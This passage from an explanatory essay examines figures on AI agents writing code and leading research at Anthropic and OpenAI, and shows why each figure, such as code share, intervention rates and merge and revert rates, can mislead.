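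Figures from routine work are less affected by this selection, though the best-known ones come from the companies that sell the models. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025.

This figure measures only who typed the code. Suppose a team's engineers write 10,000 lines a month by hand. If they keep doing so and agents add 40,000 lines, the agents' share is 80%, even though the agents haven't replaced any of the engineers' work. The share also rises if agents use more lines than engineers for the same job, and in earlier benchmarks agents' code was often wordy. The figure doesn't show who chose the features or how many of the agents' attempts people threw away before merging.

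In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure that is more relevant to human guidance. It said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each piece of work Claude had led, so the measure depends on a model's judgement of what counts as leading. The increase is probably too large to be an effect of the ratings alone, but nobody outside the company has checked the figures.

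In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported the same month that, by OpenAI's numbers, people had intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

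The agents might have completed some of the tasks in which people intervened without that help. Suppose 60 out of 100 tasks succeeded and people stepped in during 31 of the 60. The other 29 succeeded without help. Some of the 31 might have failed without the intervention, while in others a person may just have saved the agent some time. The success rate without supervision could then be anywhere from 29% to 60%, or higher if some interventions did harm. To find out, OpenAI would have to run similar tasks without supervision and compare the results.

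He and colleagues (July 2026) studied a much larger number of ordinary projects, following 802 developers whose pull requests (proposed code changes) doubled in number. The shares that reviewers merged and that developers later reverted both stayed about the same. This is some of the best evidence that agents can speed up normal work without an obvious loss of quality, because it doesn't rest on a single exceptional project.

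Stable merge and revert rates don't rule out problems, though. If a team used to merge 80 changes a month and revert two, it now merges 160 and reverts four, and its reviewers have twice as much to read. Gergely's newsletter lists worry about the growing amount of code to review as a new trend. Reviewers who are short of time may approve changes they would once have questioned, which would keep the merge rate steady while standards fell. The revert rate reflects only faults that somebody notices and can easily undo, so it can miss a duplicated function that stays in the code for years.

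In all of this work, people chose what to build. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on tasks that included that kind of judgement. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

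Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail at such work. Authors who already have their own answer to a question may be hard to please, though they also know the question best. The agents could check that their programs ran, as Sumner's agents could, but they could not test whether the experiments they had chosen would answer the question.
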